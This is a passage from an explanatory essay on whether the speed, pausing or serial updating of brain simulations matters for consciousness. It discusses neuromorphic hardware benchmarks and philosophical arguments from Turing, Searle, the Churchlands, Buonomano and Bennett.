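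The neuroAIx team made the next big jump with programmable chips, whose logic engineers can rewire for a particular task. The team's system has 35 of these chips and its own shortcuts for carrying spikes. Senk and colleagues note that ordinary processors take longer to send messages between nodes than neuroAIx takes to complete an entire step. On a graphics chip, the program must start four separate operations for every step of 100 microseconds of model time, and starting each one takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Those 10 microseconds per step prevent this kind of program from running much faster than ten times real time, however quickly the chip does the arithmetic.

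The Graphcore chips, designed for machine learning, keep memory right beside each processor and take about 4.4 microseconds per step. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 at best. With only 77,000 neurons to divide among the chips, communication soon takes more time than the extra processors save. Extra nodes did speed up Feng and colleagues' simulation, because their network was so much larger that each node still had plenty to calculate.

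Connecting several patches of cortex can also push a simulation back below real time. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, each based on an adapted microcircuit. The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and each area ran on its own graphics chip. On average, the simulation ran 15 times slower than real time. In 2018, a different program on the same type of chip had run a single microcircuit only 1.8 times slower than real time. In the 2025 simulation, each chip handled more than twice as many synapses and also had to exchange spikes with the others. Golosio and colleagues link variation in speed between runs to fluctuations in the network's activity.

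### A fruit fly's brain on Loihi 2

The microcircuit's connections are random within each pair of neuron groups, but a real brain's wiring is less convenient to simulate. In the connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, most neurons have a modest number of connections but a few have around 10,000. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted this network onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The network has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which they reduced to 15 million connections by merging synapses between the same two neurons.

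Loihi 2 is neuromorphic but digital. It updates leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in time steps, like the supercomputers, but each small processor keeps its neurons' connections in its own memory and sends short messages when they fire. In their main test, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through the brain, where only about 0.3 percent of the neurons became active. Simulating one second of this activity took 4.4 seconds in Brian 2, a standard simulation program for ordinary computers, and 0.054 seconds on Loihi 2. Brian 2 was therefore about four times slower than a fly, and Loihi 2 almost 19 times faster.

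Some of that gap is probably due to a slow baseline. A single graphics chip had already run the microcircuit, which has 20 times as many connections, faster than real time. The chips also ran a slightly altered model that limited the strongest connections and fed in the stimulus differently. These changes affected some neurons' firing rates, and Wang and colleagues reproduced the differences by making the same changes in an ordinary simulation.

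They then made all the neurons fire at random at a chosen rate, and weakened the connections so that the spikes had almost no effect on other neurons. This made the network useless as a model of a fly, but it shows how the amount of spiking affects the speed. The figures are seconds of wall-clock time per second of model time:

| Spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
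|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 1.75 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 5.79 | 4.80 |

Between 5 and 10 spikes per second, Loihi 2 goes from faster than a living brain to slower. Brian 2 hardly slows down over the same range, so it must spend most of its time on work that doesn't depend on how many neurons fire. In the last column, the steps are ten times longer, so there are a tenth as many updates. This cut the time for the quiet sugar test from 0.054 to 0.012 seconds, but at 40 spikes per second it saves only about a sixth of the time, because there are just as many spikes to deliver. The longer steps also change the model slightly, since the fly neurons' delay of 1.8 milliseconds and rest period of 2.2 milliseconds both become 2 milliseconds.

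### The same model on both sides of real time

In twelve years, simulations of the microcircuit went from a few hundred times slower than biology to more than 20 times faster, while its neurons kept the same time constants in model time. The real-time factor depends on the machine, the program, the size of the network and how active the neurons are at the time, so it is not a property of the model. A slower simulation isn't necessarily more faithful. The K computer's random network ran 75 times slower than Fugaku's detailed mouse cortex.

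This makes the absolute-timescale view awkward to apply to digital simulations, though it does not refute it. If experience needs processes of a certain duration, whether a simulated brain meets the requirement depends on the computer running it. It might meet the requirement on the 2019 SpiNNaker machine but not on the Graphcore chips. It might even meet the requirement when activity is low and fail when activity is high during the same run.

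Supporters of the relative-dynamics view hold that uniform slowing leaves experience unchanged, but most of these simulations do not slow a brain down uniformly. On Loihi 2, a simulated second with 10 spikes per neuron takes about six times as long to run as one with a single spike per neuron. Supporters therefore have to decide whether the proportions that matter are those of model time or physical time. If they choose model time, the unevenness doesn't matter. If they choose physical time, an ordinary digital simulation constantly distorts the proportions, stretching its busiest moments the most. Functionalists who care only about the order of the steps can ignore the problem. It also doesn't arise on the 2019 SpiNNaker machine, which completed every 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds of wall-clock time, however many neurons had fired.

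## A simulation that is paused, or worked out by hand over centuries

Some functionalists think that only the order of a simulation's steps matters, so an uneven pace, a pause or a slow clock makes no difference to experience, and neither does replacing the machine with a clerk and a pencil. The main argument for this position starts from the standard mathematical model of computation.

### The argument from Turing machines

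Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next internal state. Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, and the machine has to add one. Starting from the right, the head changes a 1 to 0 and moves left, changes the next 1 to 0 and moves left, then changes the 0 to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. This took three steps, but the table doesn't specify how long a step takes, so each could have taken a nanosecond or a century.

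The argument runs as follows:

1. The rules, and the sequence of states they produce, determine which computation a Turing machine carries out.
2. The model gives no duration to a step or to the gap between steps.
3. Two runs that follow the same rules through the same states are therefore the same computation, however fast they go and wherever they pause.
4. Experience depends only on the computation.
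5. Changes of speed and pauses therefore make no difference to experience.

The first two premises describe a piece of mathematics, and the third line follows from them. The argument depends most on the fourth line, because only that line mentions experience.

The conclusion is also broader than the relative-dynamics view, which holds that the proportions of events matter as well as their order. A brain simulation preserves those proportions as numbers of steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds, the program multiplies the voltage's distance from rest by about 0.99 at each step. After 100 steps, about 37 percent of the distance remains, as in a neuron after 10 milliseconds. A clerk who did one multiplication a day would get the same figure after 100 days of work, even with a month's break in the middle.

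Most ways of rejecting the fourth premise have nothing to do with speed. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process, because somebody who already has experience must first divide continuous physical changes into a finite set of meaningful states. Fekete argues that a digital simulation of neurons corresponds only partly to the neurons and cannot realise some basic properties of experience. If either is right, running the simulation at biological speed would not help.

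A functionalist can also reject the premise as worded. Campero and colleagues cite O'Ritchie and Klein's proposal, based on real-time computing, that correct timing can be part of what a computation is. If so, experience could depend on both the computation and its speed. Mogensen has also criticised the argument in his work on felt duration.

Refuting the argument does not show that speed matters. Kanai and Ma say that a critic who denies experience to a brain simulation must name the missing structure and explain why experience requires it. It is just as reasonable to ask a critic who objects to a simulation's speed to name the missing duration and explain why experience requires it.

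### A thousand-year pause

The philosopher Derek Shiller, one of Campero's co-authors, asks what would happen if someone stopped a computation midway through an experience and left it for 1,000 years. The experience might stretch over the whole millennium, or the subject might feel nothing during the pause. Shiller also imagines a computer whose clock ticks once every thousand years, and asks whether its experiences would come and go.

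According to the numbered argument, the pause adds no step and so adds nothing to the experience. The machine restarts in exactly the state in which it stopped, so a subject who was halfway through hearing a note hears the rest as though nothing had happened. The subject will not report a gap, but as with a sped-up emulation, that is weak evidence that the experience had none.

The argument does not settle whether any experience is present in the five-hundredth year of a thousand-year pause. A functionalist can plausibly answer no, because a computation consists of transitions between states and none takes place that year. But the stored states of a digital simulation also stay unchanged between updates during an ordinary run, if only for a few microseconds on the fastest machines. If experience stops whenever the stored state stops changing, it also stops and restarts throughout an ordinary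 run, and the thousand-year pause is just an unusually long gap.

A functionalist can avoid having to say whether experience continues during a pause by treating it as belonging to a whole stretch of processing. A game of chess by post can take two years and have the same moves as a game that took ten minutes, and nobody needs to decide whether it is going on while both players are asleep. This comparison is harder to accept for pain, because we tend to think there is a fact about whether somebody is in pain right now. A functionalist who accepts it has to give up that idea for times shorter than a step, or explain it in some other way.

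Slowing a computer's clock differs from slowing a brain uniformly, because the transistors don't switch more slowly. They still switch in a tiny fraction of a second after each tick, then stay idle until the next one. Shiller's second machine therefore has very long pauses between very fast events. Making an analog chip's capacitors larger and its currents weaker would stretch the events themselves. A supporter of relative dynamics who cares about physical proportions could accept the slowed analog chip and have doubts about the slow-clocked computer. One who cares about model time would accept both.

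### Replacing neurons with people

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined giving a billion people in China two-way radios so that together they could reproduce the functional organisation of a mind and control an artificial body for an hour. Block doubted that the nation would have experiences of its own, and concluded that the right functional organisation may not be enough for experience.

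Block's objection does not depend on speed, but a nation of people would be slow. If each person stood in for a neuron and took 10 seconds to do what it does in 10 milliseconds, the nation would run 1,000 times slower than a brain, and Block's hour would cover only 3.6 seconds of model time. Campero and colleagues point out that the moral of the story is unclear. It might be that no system engineered to compute can be conscious, or only that the parts of a conscious system need a certain spacing and timing. Replacing the people with a billion fast chips connected in the same way should reduce doubts that come from the slowness, but not doubts that following rules produces experience.

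A single clerk would be far slower than the nation. The cortical microcircuit in Schöfmann and colleagues' tests, which models the tissue under a square millimetre of brain surface, needs about 770 million neuron updates and 960 million synaptic deliveries for each second of model time. At one operation per second, without sleep, a clerk would take about 55 years to work out one second of activity and would finish less than four seconds in two centuries.

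John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, also has a person doing a computer's work. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, producing answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the person runs the program without understanding Chinese. People often apply the argument to experience as well.

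Douglas Hofstadter replied in *The Mind's I* (1981), which he edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He treated Searle's room as one setting of five dials, which control the simulation's material, level of detail and physical size, and the size and speed of the worker who carries it out. Other settings give other thought experiments, including one in which a tiny, extremely fast demon does the work of the connections in a real brain. In Searle's setting, a full-sized person moves pieces of paper at a human pace, which draws attention to the person and makes it hard to imagine that the whole system might understand.

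Hofstadter's dials are a good reason to distrust a judgment about experience that changes when only the speed changes. This applies to fast systems too. A room that answers within a second seems more like a mind partly because we are used to minds that answer that quickly, and this familiarity is not evidence of experience.

### The luminous room

The best-known thought experiment about rate comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Their article *Could a Machine Think?* appeared in *Scientific American* in January 1990 beside a new statement of Searle's argument. They set out a parallel argument about light, with the same form:

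| Searle's argument | The Churchlands' parallel |
|---|---|
| Programs are purely formal: they manipulate symbols by their shape | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Minds have content: thoughts are about things | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Manipulating symbols is not by itself enough for content | Forces are not by themselves enough for luminance |
| So running a program is not enough for a mind | So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |

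The conclusion on the right is false. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell correctly proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic of the time who tries to refute him with an experiment in which a man stands in a dark room and pumps a bar magnet up and down. The critic reasons that if Maxwell is right, the moving magnet should send out electromagnetic waves and light up the room. The room stays dark, so the critic declares it inconceivable that moving forces around could amount to light.

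Maxwell could answer that the magnet is moving far too slowly. The critic would reply that speed is irrelevant, because the room already contains everything light requires under the theory. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they are much too long and too weak for the eye to detect. At three strokes a second, their wavelength is about 100,000 kilometres, while visible light oscillates roughly 500 trillion times a second and has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The critic is wrong to conclude that light is not electromagnetic waves just because people cannot see the ones in the room.

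The Churchlands argued that Searle's third premise rests on the same kind of impression. The Chinese room seems to contain no understanding, but without a good theory of understanding, nobody can rule it out from how the room seems. The Churchlands too had doubts about conventional rule-following programs and expected more from machines organised like brains, and they did not predict that a faster room would think.

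Searle replied in the same issue that the analogy fails because the account of light is causal. Electromagnetic waves have physical powers, and research could discover that producing light is one of them. Formal symbols have no such powers. They can only bring about the next step of the program when a machine runs it, so there is nothing further to discover about the physics of zeros and ones.

This objection is fair if the claim is that an abstract program, which has no speed, produces a mind. But a particular run of the program is a physical process with a speed, currents, temperatures and other properties that might matter. Searle's reply doesn't support the absolute-timescale view, because he agrees with the functionalist that speed makes no difference to what computation alone can produce. He disagrees with the functionalist in thinking that computation alone produces no mind at any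 speed.

Comparing experience to light could support either view of whether a slow simulation has experiences. All electromagnetic waves are the same kind of thing, whatever their frequency. If experience is like them, a slow simulation might have experiences that outsiders cannot recognise because they unfold over centuries. If experience is more like visible light, it might require a minimum speed. A pigment molecule in the eye changes shape only if a single photon delivers enough energy, and a photon's energy is proportional to its frequency. Waves from a magnet moved by hand would not trigger that change, however long the eye was exposed to them.

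The absolute-timescale view needs a counterpart to photon energy. Its supporters would have to identify an effect that appears only when neural processes run at certain physical rates, and then connect that effect to experience. The luminous room makes it easier to believe that such an effect could exist, but gives no evidence that it does.

### Why deadlines matter to intelligence

In *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that practical intelligence requires speed. An animal that needs a week to recognise a predator will not survive, however good its reasoning. On this view, the slowness of Searle's Chinese room matters. A person working through the rules by hand would be too slow to hold a conversation, and a system that slow could not look after itself.

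That slowness is relative to something else. The animal's reasoning is too slow because the predator is fast. If the predator also took a week to cross the clearing, the animal would be in no more danger than before. Likewise, if the machine slows a simulated person and the simulated room by the same factor, the person still catches the ball and answers before the other speaker loses patience. Dennett's point therefore explains why a slow system would be bad at living among us. It would show that the system lacks experience only if experience requires success at such tasks in the outside world, which is close to the coupling view.

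### A life computed at one turn of a crank

In a blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss goes to the opposite extreme, imagining a complex system of gears that performs all the computation of a deterministic brain. In a world with Newtonian physics, the gears could be perfectly rigid and mesh perfectly, so that a movement at one end would reach the other end instantly. A single turn of a crank would then compute an entire life. Later results would still depend on earlier ones, but all the results would appear at the same time.

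Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or a flow of experience lasting many years requires no real time. A commenter on the post gives the example of a day that starts with a sensation of red and ends with a sensation of green. Very plausibly, any stream of experience exactly like that one must have the green after the red, but neither comes first in the gears.

The gears could not exist in our world, because a push travels through a solid at the speed of sound in that material and can never travel faster than light. Another commenter objects that a computing device must also give off some energy as heat to settle into each new state. Pruss answers that the crank drives everything directly and that the design needs no memory elements that flip and lock. The machine therefore differs from a Turing machine in that it never passes through a sequence of states. Because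 it has no memory that changes, the gears for the red sensation and the gears for the green sensation have to be separate parts.

A functionalist who thinks a computation must happen in sequence can reject the gears example. So can a supporter of relative dynamics. Speeding up a brain by any finite factor, even a trillion, preserves the order of events and the proportions between intervals, but at infinite speed every interval is zero and there are no proportions to preserve. The example is hardest for someone who thinks only logical dependence matters, whether or not one event happens before another.

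Pruss also has a worry about his own argument, which is that the causal order inside a system may make up an internal time as real as clock time. The gears would then have a before and after. In the comments he tests this idea with Alice, a conscious computer that saves its memory after four days. On day five Alice thinks about the foundations of mathematics, and on day six about group theory. An operator then restores the backup, so on day seven Alice thinks about foundations again. Nothing computed on day six affects day seven. Yet Pruss thinks that if day five was unpleasant, it would be rational for Alice on day six to dread the restoration, because the unpleasant experience comes next.

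If he is right, the order of Alice's experiences does not follow the causal links in the computation. A functionalist could reply that the restored Alice continues from day four, so days five and seven are two continuations of the same earlier life. Whether the dread is rational then depends on what makes a later subject the same person as an earlier one.

### Experience compared with music

Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues against digital consciousness by imagining a computer with a very slow clock. In The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, he supposes that someone claims an artificial neural network is conscious, and asks whether it would be stuck in one subjective state for a whole year if its computer ran at one cycle per year. He thinks most theories of consciousness implicitly assume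 a brain whose activity changes continuously. On these theories, he writes, consciousness is like music and exists only as it flows through time.

In the interview *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Buonomano makes a similar comparison with life. He says it makes no sense to ask whether a frozen organism is alive, because life consists of processes such as metabolism and reproduction. He says he is speculating when he claims that standard digital computers would not support consciousness.

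In a 2026 paper, summarised by Dror, Bergerbest and Salti in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, Buonomano argues that digital computers cannot support the continuous dynamics that experience needs, especially the sense that time is flowing. His reason is that a digital computer works in discrete, simulated time, and a user can pause it without affecting the computation. He allows that an artificial system with continuous-time dynamics might eventually be conscious. *Only what is alive can be conscious* ties continuous time more closely to biology, on the ground that living things must constantly resist decay.

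Buonomano's argument combines an objection about pausing with one about discrete steps, and the objection about pausing is weaker. A paused computer might have no experience during the pause and still have experience while it runs, just as silence in the middle of a concert does not stop the rest from being music. The fact that a computation can be paused without changing its result would count against experience only if experience could not survive an interruption, and Buonomano needs a separate argument for that.

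The complaint about discrete steps is harder to assess. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) replies to such arguments that a difference between brains and computers need not matter for consciousness. It considers the objection that a digital machine's limited precision prevents it from following the exact path of a chaotic continuous system. The two do drift apart, but the digital version can keep the same long-run statistical behaviour. Every computer is also continuous in a sense, because a transistor's voltage passes through intermediate values when it switches, though engineers design the rest of the machine to ignore them. Buonomano would presumably answer that the changes in the simulated neurons are still discrete, but he would then have to explain why continuity is needed at that level.

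Neither complaint is about speed. BrainScaleS seems to avoid both, because its voltages are continuous and users cannot pause its neurons partway through a run, yet it works at least 1,000 times faster than a brain. In his interview with Middlebrooks, Buonomano says that a brain can run the same sequence of neural activity in one second or in half a second, as when a person speaks more quickly. He sees nothing profound in the change of speed, though he is talking about how neurons control timing, not about experience.

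The comparison with music doesn't settle whether speed matters. A tune is the same tune at half the tempo, which fits the relative-dynamics view. But if somebody slows a recording 1,000 times, a note that vibrated 440 times a second vibrates less than once every two seconds, and nobody can hear it. This might be only a limit of the listener's senses, as with the light from the magnet.

### Replaying activity without its causes

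Two online writers, both inspired by Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, start with a slow simulation and go on to consider whether recorded data could have experiences. The blogger Domenic imagines a computer that takes twenty minutes to run ten minutes of his simulated brain, and thinks the simulated Domenic would still experience ten minutes. He then replaces the simulation with a program that reads the same numbers from a disk, and after that with numbers on paper. He sees no step at which the experience would stop, and concludes that the mathematical structure would have the experience even if nobody wrote it down. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* makes a similar argument but is less confident about experience when the recorded states are only stored on a hard disk.

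A good place to stop comes earlier, at the first recording. In a slow simulation, each state produces the next, so changing a neuron's voltage at step 5,000 could affect everything after it. When a program reads the states from a disk, changing number 5,000 has no effect on number 5,001. For this reason, Kanai and Ma exclude what they call "mere trace players" from the systems that implement a brain's computation, but a simulation doesn't become a trace player just by running slowly.

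In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) examine replay more closely by simulating a tiny visual system with two input nodes and a ring of five neurons. A green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light activated only one input and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the voltage of every neuron during the green light and then played the recordings back into the same neurons. The five neurons stand in for whatever larger computation a functionalist thinks is sufficient for experience.

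Gidon and colleagues replayed the recorded activity in two ways. A feedforward replay overwrites each neuron's voltage with the recorded value, so the timing of the activity is the same as before but the neurons no longer affect one another. A feedback replay uses a voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's actual voltage with the recorded one and injects current only when they differ. When they showed the system a red light during a feedback replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green.

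When they showed it a green light, the clamp had nothing to correct, so it injected no current. The neurons drove one another exactly as they had in the original run. But with the clamp on, the system could no longer have responded differently to a red light. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes only what would have happened under other conditions.

This is a problem for the fourth premise of the numbered argument. On the usual definition, a computation includes the rules for inputs that never arrive, so switching on the clamp changes the computation. If experience depends only on the computation, the clamp might change or abolish the subject's experience without affecting any neuron. Gidon and colleagues find this paradoxical and take it as a challenge to computational functionalism.

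A functionalist could reply that the clamp is part of the brain's surroundings and that the brain's own computation has not changed. The neurons and their connections are intact, and each neuron would still respond to different inputs if the clamp were not ready to intervene. Gidon and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the clamp belongs to the system because it changes which states the system can reach. The dispute is then about where the computing system ends, and the definition of a Turing machine does not settle that for a physical brain.

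Slowing a simulation does almost the reverse of what replay does:

| Case | Physical timing of the activity | Earlier activity causes later activity | A different input would change the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow simulation | Changed | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation with a long pause | Changed by one gap | Yes | Yes |
| Feedforward replay | Unchanged | No | No |
| Feedback replay with matching light | Unchanged | Yes | No |

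The replay argument therefore gives no reason to think that a slow simulation lacks experience. It may defeat the premise that the argument for ignoring speed depends on, but someone who gives up that premise can still hold that neurons driving one another are enough for experience at any pace. Replay raises a different problem for the absolute-timescale view. Even the feedforward version leaves every duration unchanged, so anyone who denies that this version has experience must require something besides the right durations.

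## A single processor that updates each neuron in turn

A computer with only one processor has to update its modelled neurons one by one within each time step. Suppose such a machine simulates the cortical microcircuit, with about 77,000 neurons and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and spends a microsecond on each neuron. Each step then takes about 77 milliseconds to compute, not counting the time needed to deliver spikes. Two neurons that fire in the same step fire simultaneously in model time, but the processor may calculate one spike up to 77 milliseconds before the other.

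Someone who hears a bell while looking at a red door usually has one experience that includes both. If the activity underlying hearing the bell and the activity underlying seeing the colour never happen at the same time, it is unclear whether a single experience could include both.

### Occurrence and co-instantiation

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, raised this problem in a 2025 doctoral thesis and called it the Temporal Gap. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, gives it a mathematical form. A moment of experience is treated there as a list of ingredients, each of which is a physical fact about the system, such as the firing of a certain group of neurons. Let Φ be the set of states the system could be in, only one of which can hold at a time. An ingredient is then a subset of Φ, containing the states in which that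 fact is true. For a window of time W, there are two ways in which the system might have all the ingredients:

- **Occurrence:** for every ingredient, there is some time in W at which it is true.
- **Co-instantiation:** there is some time in W at which every ingredient is true.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but Bennett shows with a small example that the converse is false. Let Φ contain three states, a, b and c. Ingredient p is true in a and c, and ingredient q is true in b and c, so both are true only in c. If the system goes from a to b during the window, p is true at the first time and q at the second, but the system never enters c. For instance, p could be a left lamp being on and q a right lamp being on. Both lamps would be on during the window, but never at the same time.

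Measuring time in model steps cannot close this gap. Bennett measures time at each level of description by the changes visible at that level, so one step may cover any number of physical changes. In the serial simulation, one model step covers at least 77,000 of them. Bennett also proves that a higher-level description of a moment has a physical counterpart that is true in exactly the same states. We can therefore ask whether the physical facts in that counterpart ever hold at the same time, even if they fall within one model step.

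### Chord and Arpeggio

Bennett then states two rival postulates, Chord and Arpeggio, named after playing notes together and playing them one after another. According to Chord, a system experiences a moment only if all its ingredients are true together at some instant in the window. According to Arpeggio, each ingredient must be true at some time in the window, and a system can experience at least some moments whose ingredients are never all true together.

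A theorem connects Chord to hardware. Suppose a moment needs n contributors active at once, and a machine can have at most c active at once, a limit Bennett calls its concurrency capacity. If c is less than n, some contributor is always inactive, so the machine never satisfies Chord for that moment, however long the window. The machine can still satisfy the occurrence condition by activating the contributors in turn. A strictly serial processor has a capacity of one, so under Chord it cannot experience any moment that needs two or more contributors active at once.

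If a moment of experience required every neuron to update at once, many parallel machines could not produce one either. The Graphcore chips that ran the microcircuit fastest had fewer than half as many threads as the network had neurons, so they could not update all the neurons at once.

The theorem does not show that these machines lack experience, because the mathematics does not settle whether Chord or Arpeggio is correct. Bennett says this, and leaves "the system experiences this moment" as an undefined term that each postulate constrains differently. Chord is attractive because the parts of an experience seem to be present together, but a description of simultaneous events need not have simultaneous parts. Someone can write that two bells rang at once, even though they write the words one after another. A supporter of Chord has to explain why experience differs from a description in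 this respect.

Bennett also argues that Arpeggio is too permissive, because even a river or an old rock might satisfy it over a long enough window. This objection would be serious if satisfying Arpeggio were sufficient for experience, but Bennett defines it as only a necessary condition. Someone who accepts Arpeggio can add other requirements that exclude rocks. Bennett's own wider theory does this by requiring a conscious system to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other events.

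### Evidence from brains

Bennett takes Chord as a working hypothesis because of three lines of evidence from neuroscience. The first comes from masking experiments, in which a second stimulus can prevent people from consciously seeing the first. When people did see the first stimulus, gamma rhythms in distant parts of the cortex briefly synchronised, though local activity was similar whether they saw it or not. The second comes from TMS-EEG, in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. During non-REM sleep, the response is strong near the pulse but does not spread. The third is that the perturbational complexity index, which measures how widely and variedly such responses spread, tracks the level of consciousness across waking, sleep, anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness.

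These findings are good evidence that experience in humans depends on coordination between brain areas, but weaker evidence for Chord. Two rhythms count as phase-synchronised if the lag between them stays steady, even if one always peaks several milliseconds after the other. The response to a magnetic pulse reaches different areas at different times, so the sleep results show a loss of communication between areas, and areas can communicate without all being active at the same instant. Neurons in a serial simulation also communicate, because each neuron's spikes change the inputs that the computer stores for other neurons.

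All three findings also come from brains, where events that are simultaneous for the neurons are simultaneous on the clock. In the serial simulation, two spikes that arrive in the same step add up in the usual way even if the processor calculated them 77 milliseconds apart. A good simulation of the masking experiment would therefore show the same gamma synchrony in model time. We cannot determine from the brain evidence whether synchrony in model time would be enough.

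Signals also take time to travel in living brains. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) reanalyses published estimates for the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, in 15 primates. In about 27 percent of the animals, a signal in a fibre of median thickness would take more than 25 milliseconds to cross.

Brains could still satisfy Chord despite these delays, because both hemispheres can be active while signals travel between them. Whether they do depends on what counts as an ingredient of a moment. A spike ends before the spike it triggers in the other hemisphere begins, so the brain would fail Chord for a moment whose ingredients were those two spikes. But if the ingredients were patterns of firing that lasted 50 milliseconds, they could overlap.

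### Values that stay in memory

The choice of ingredients matters even more for a computer. The processor updates the first neuron and keeps its new voltage in memory while updating the others. After the last update, memory holds all 77,000 new voltages at the same time, at least until the next step begins. If the ingredients are stored voltages, the serial machine satisfies the co-instantiation condition once in every step.

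A proof in the January 2026 version of Bennett's first paper covers a similar case. If every ingredient, once true, stays true for the rest of the window, occurrence implies co-instantiation, because all the ingredients are true together when the last one appears. In the lamp example, the system would reach state c if the left lamp stayed on until the right one came on. A simulation overwrites its voltages at every step, so they do not last through a window of many steps. But Chord requires only one instant of overlap, which occurs at the end of a single step.

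The theorem about serial processors therefore applies only if a neuron contributes while the processor is updating it, and not while its voltage is only stored in memory. Bennett seems to assume this when discussing language models in data centres, arguing that a conventional machine updates only a fraction of the model's values in any clock cycle. The assumption is somewhat plausible, because a neuron's membrane voltage acts on the cell all the time, whereas a number in memory affects the simulation only when the processor reads it. But it is a further claim about what kind of activity experience needs, and evidence about synchrony in brains does not support it. Bennett also concedes that real machines are not perfectly serial at the physical level, and that the practical question is which scale of simultaneous activity matters.

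### A limit on size

Bennett's *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* adds a second requirement to Chord. The places in the system that host the ingredients must also influence one another within the window. Otherwise, two unrelated neurons that happened to be active at the same time could count as parts of one experience.

This leads to a limit on the size of a conscious system. Let θ be the length of the window and v the highest speed of signals in the system. If two places have to exchange signals within the window, the round trip can take at most θ, so at least one of the two journeys takes no more than θ/2. The places can therefore be at most vθ/2 apart. If signals between the most distant places have to pass through h such links, the diameter D of the whole system satisfies

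D ≤ κvθ, where κ = h/2

κ is ½ when every place exchanges signals directly with every other, and 1 when they all communicate through a central hub. With a window of 20 milliseconds and signals that travel at 10 metres per second, the limit is 10 centimetres without a hub and 20 centimetres with one. Bennett takes a human brain to be about 15 centimetres across, so it would fit only with a hub. With a window of 50 milliseconds, it would fit either way.

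Bennett argues that the system's own processes set the length of the window, since the limit would mean little if one could choose any window. The window must be long enough for signals to be exchanged and, if the overlap depends on ingredients that persist, no longer than they last. An ant colony 10 metres across, whose signals move at a centimetre per second, would need a window of about 1,000 seconds even with a hub. That is too long for a colony-wide moment to be made of fast neural events in individual ants. Slower ingredients such as scent trails might last long enough, but Bennett doubts that they would meet the other requirements.

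Sendall's *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) considers a more extreme obstacle for theories in which a unified mind requires two-way signals. Signals can enter a black hole but cannot leave it. Bennett treats this as a limiting case in which the round-trip speed is zero, so no unified system could extend across the black hole's edge.

Ordinary data centres easily satisfy the size limit, since a round trip between their machines takes only microseconds. Bennett objects instead to their serial updating. The February 2026 version of the paper concluded that contemporary computers cannot host consciousness, while the March version makes that conclusion depend on Chord.

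The limit does restrict how much we can speed up a system without making it smaller. On a BrainScaleS wafer that runs 10,000 times faster than biology, a window of 20 milliseconds shrinks to 2 microseconds. A spike takes up to about 220 nanoseconds to cross the wafer and affect a neuron, so a round trip takes up to about 440 nanoseconds and fits within the window. If the neurons ran another ten times faster but spikes took just as long to cross, the window would be 200 nanoseconds, too short for that round trip.

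### Memory that moves around

Shiller, who proposed the thousand-year pause, has doubts about ordinary computers for reasons unrelated to simultaneity. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (2023), he suggests that a system might have the same functional organisation as a brain but implement it in the wrong way for consciousness. One of his concerns is that a program's data may move around. An operating system gives a program whatever memory is free, so a modelled neuron's activity may occupy one set of circuits now and another later. A living neuron usually stays in place for life, although its molecules gradually change. Shiller considers a continuity requirement, which says that the parts of a conscious system must depend on much the same material over time.

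Shiller also considers a second requirement, causal integration, under which the parts must bring about their own effects. Data in memory would fail this requirement because it does nothing until a processor reads it. This matters for the reply to Bennett above, because stored voltages may be present together but still could not make up an experience under this requirement.

To support both requirements, Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it and builds another frozen brain from new atoms, in the state that the first would have entered next. The machine then does the same with the new brain, and so on. Shiller's intuition is that this series of brains would not be conscious, even if its states matched those of a conscious brain, though he claims only that this is plausible. The example is hard to interpret because the brains are frozen, the atoms are new and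 an outside machine produces each new state, so someone who shares the intuition may not know which of these features causes it.

The continuity problem would also be easy to fix. An engineer could reserve a fixed region of memory for each neuron, as Shiller suggests, or build a chip that stores connection strengths where it uses them, as Intel's Loihi does. Reserving memory on a serial processor would solve this problem but not Bennett's, because each neuron would have a lasting physical location but the processor would still update them one at a time.

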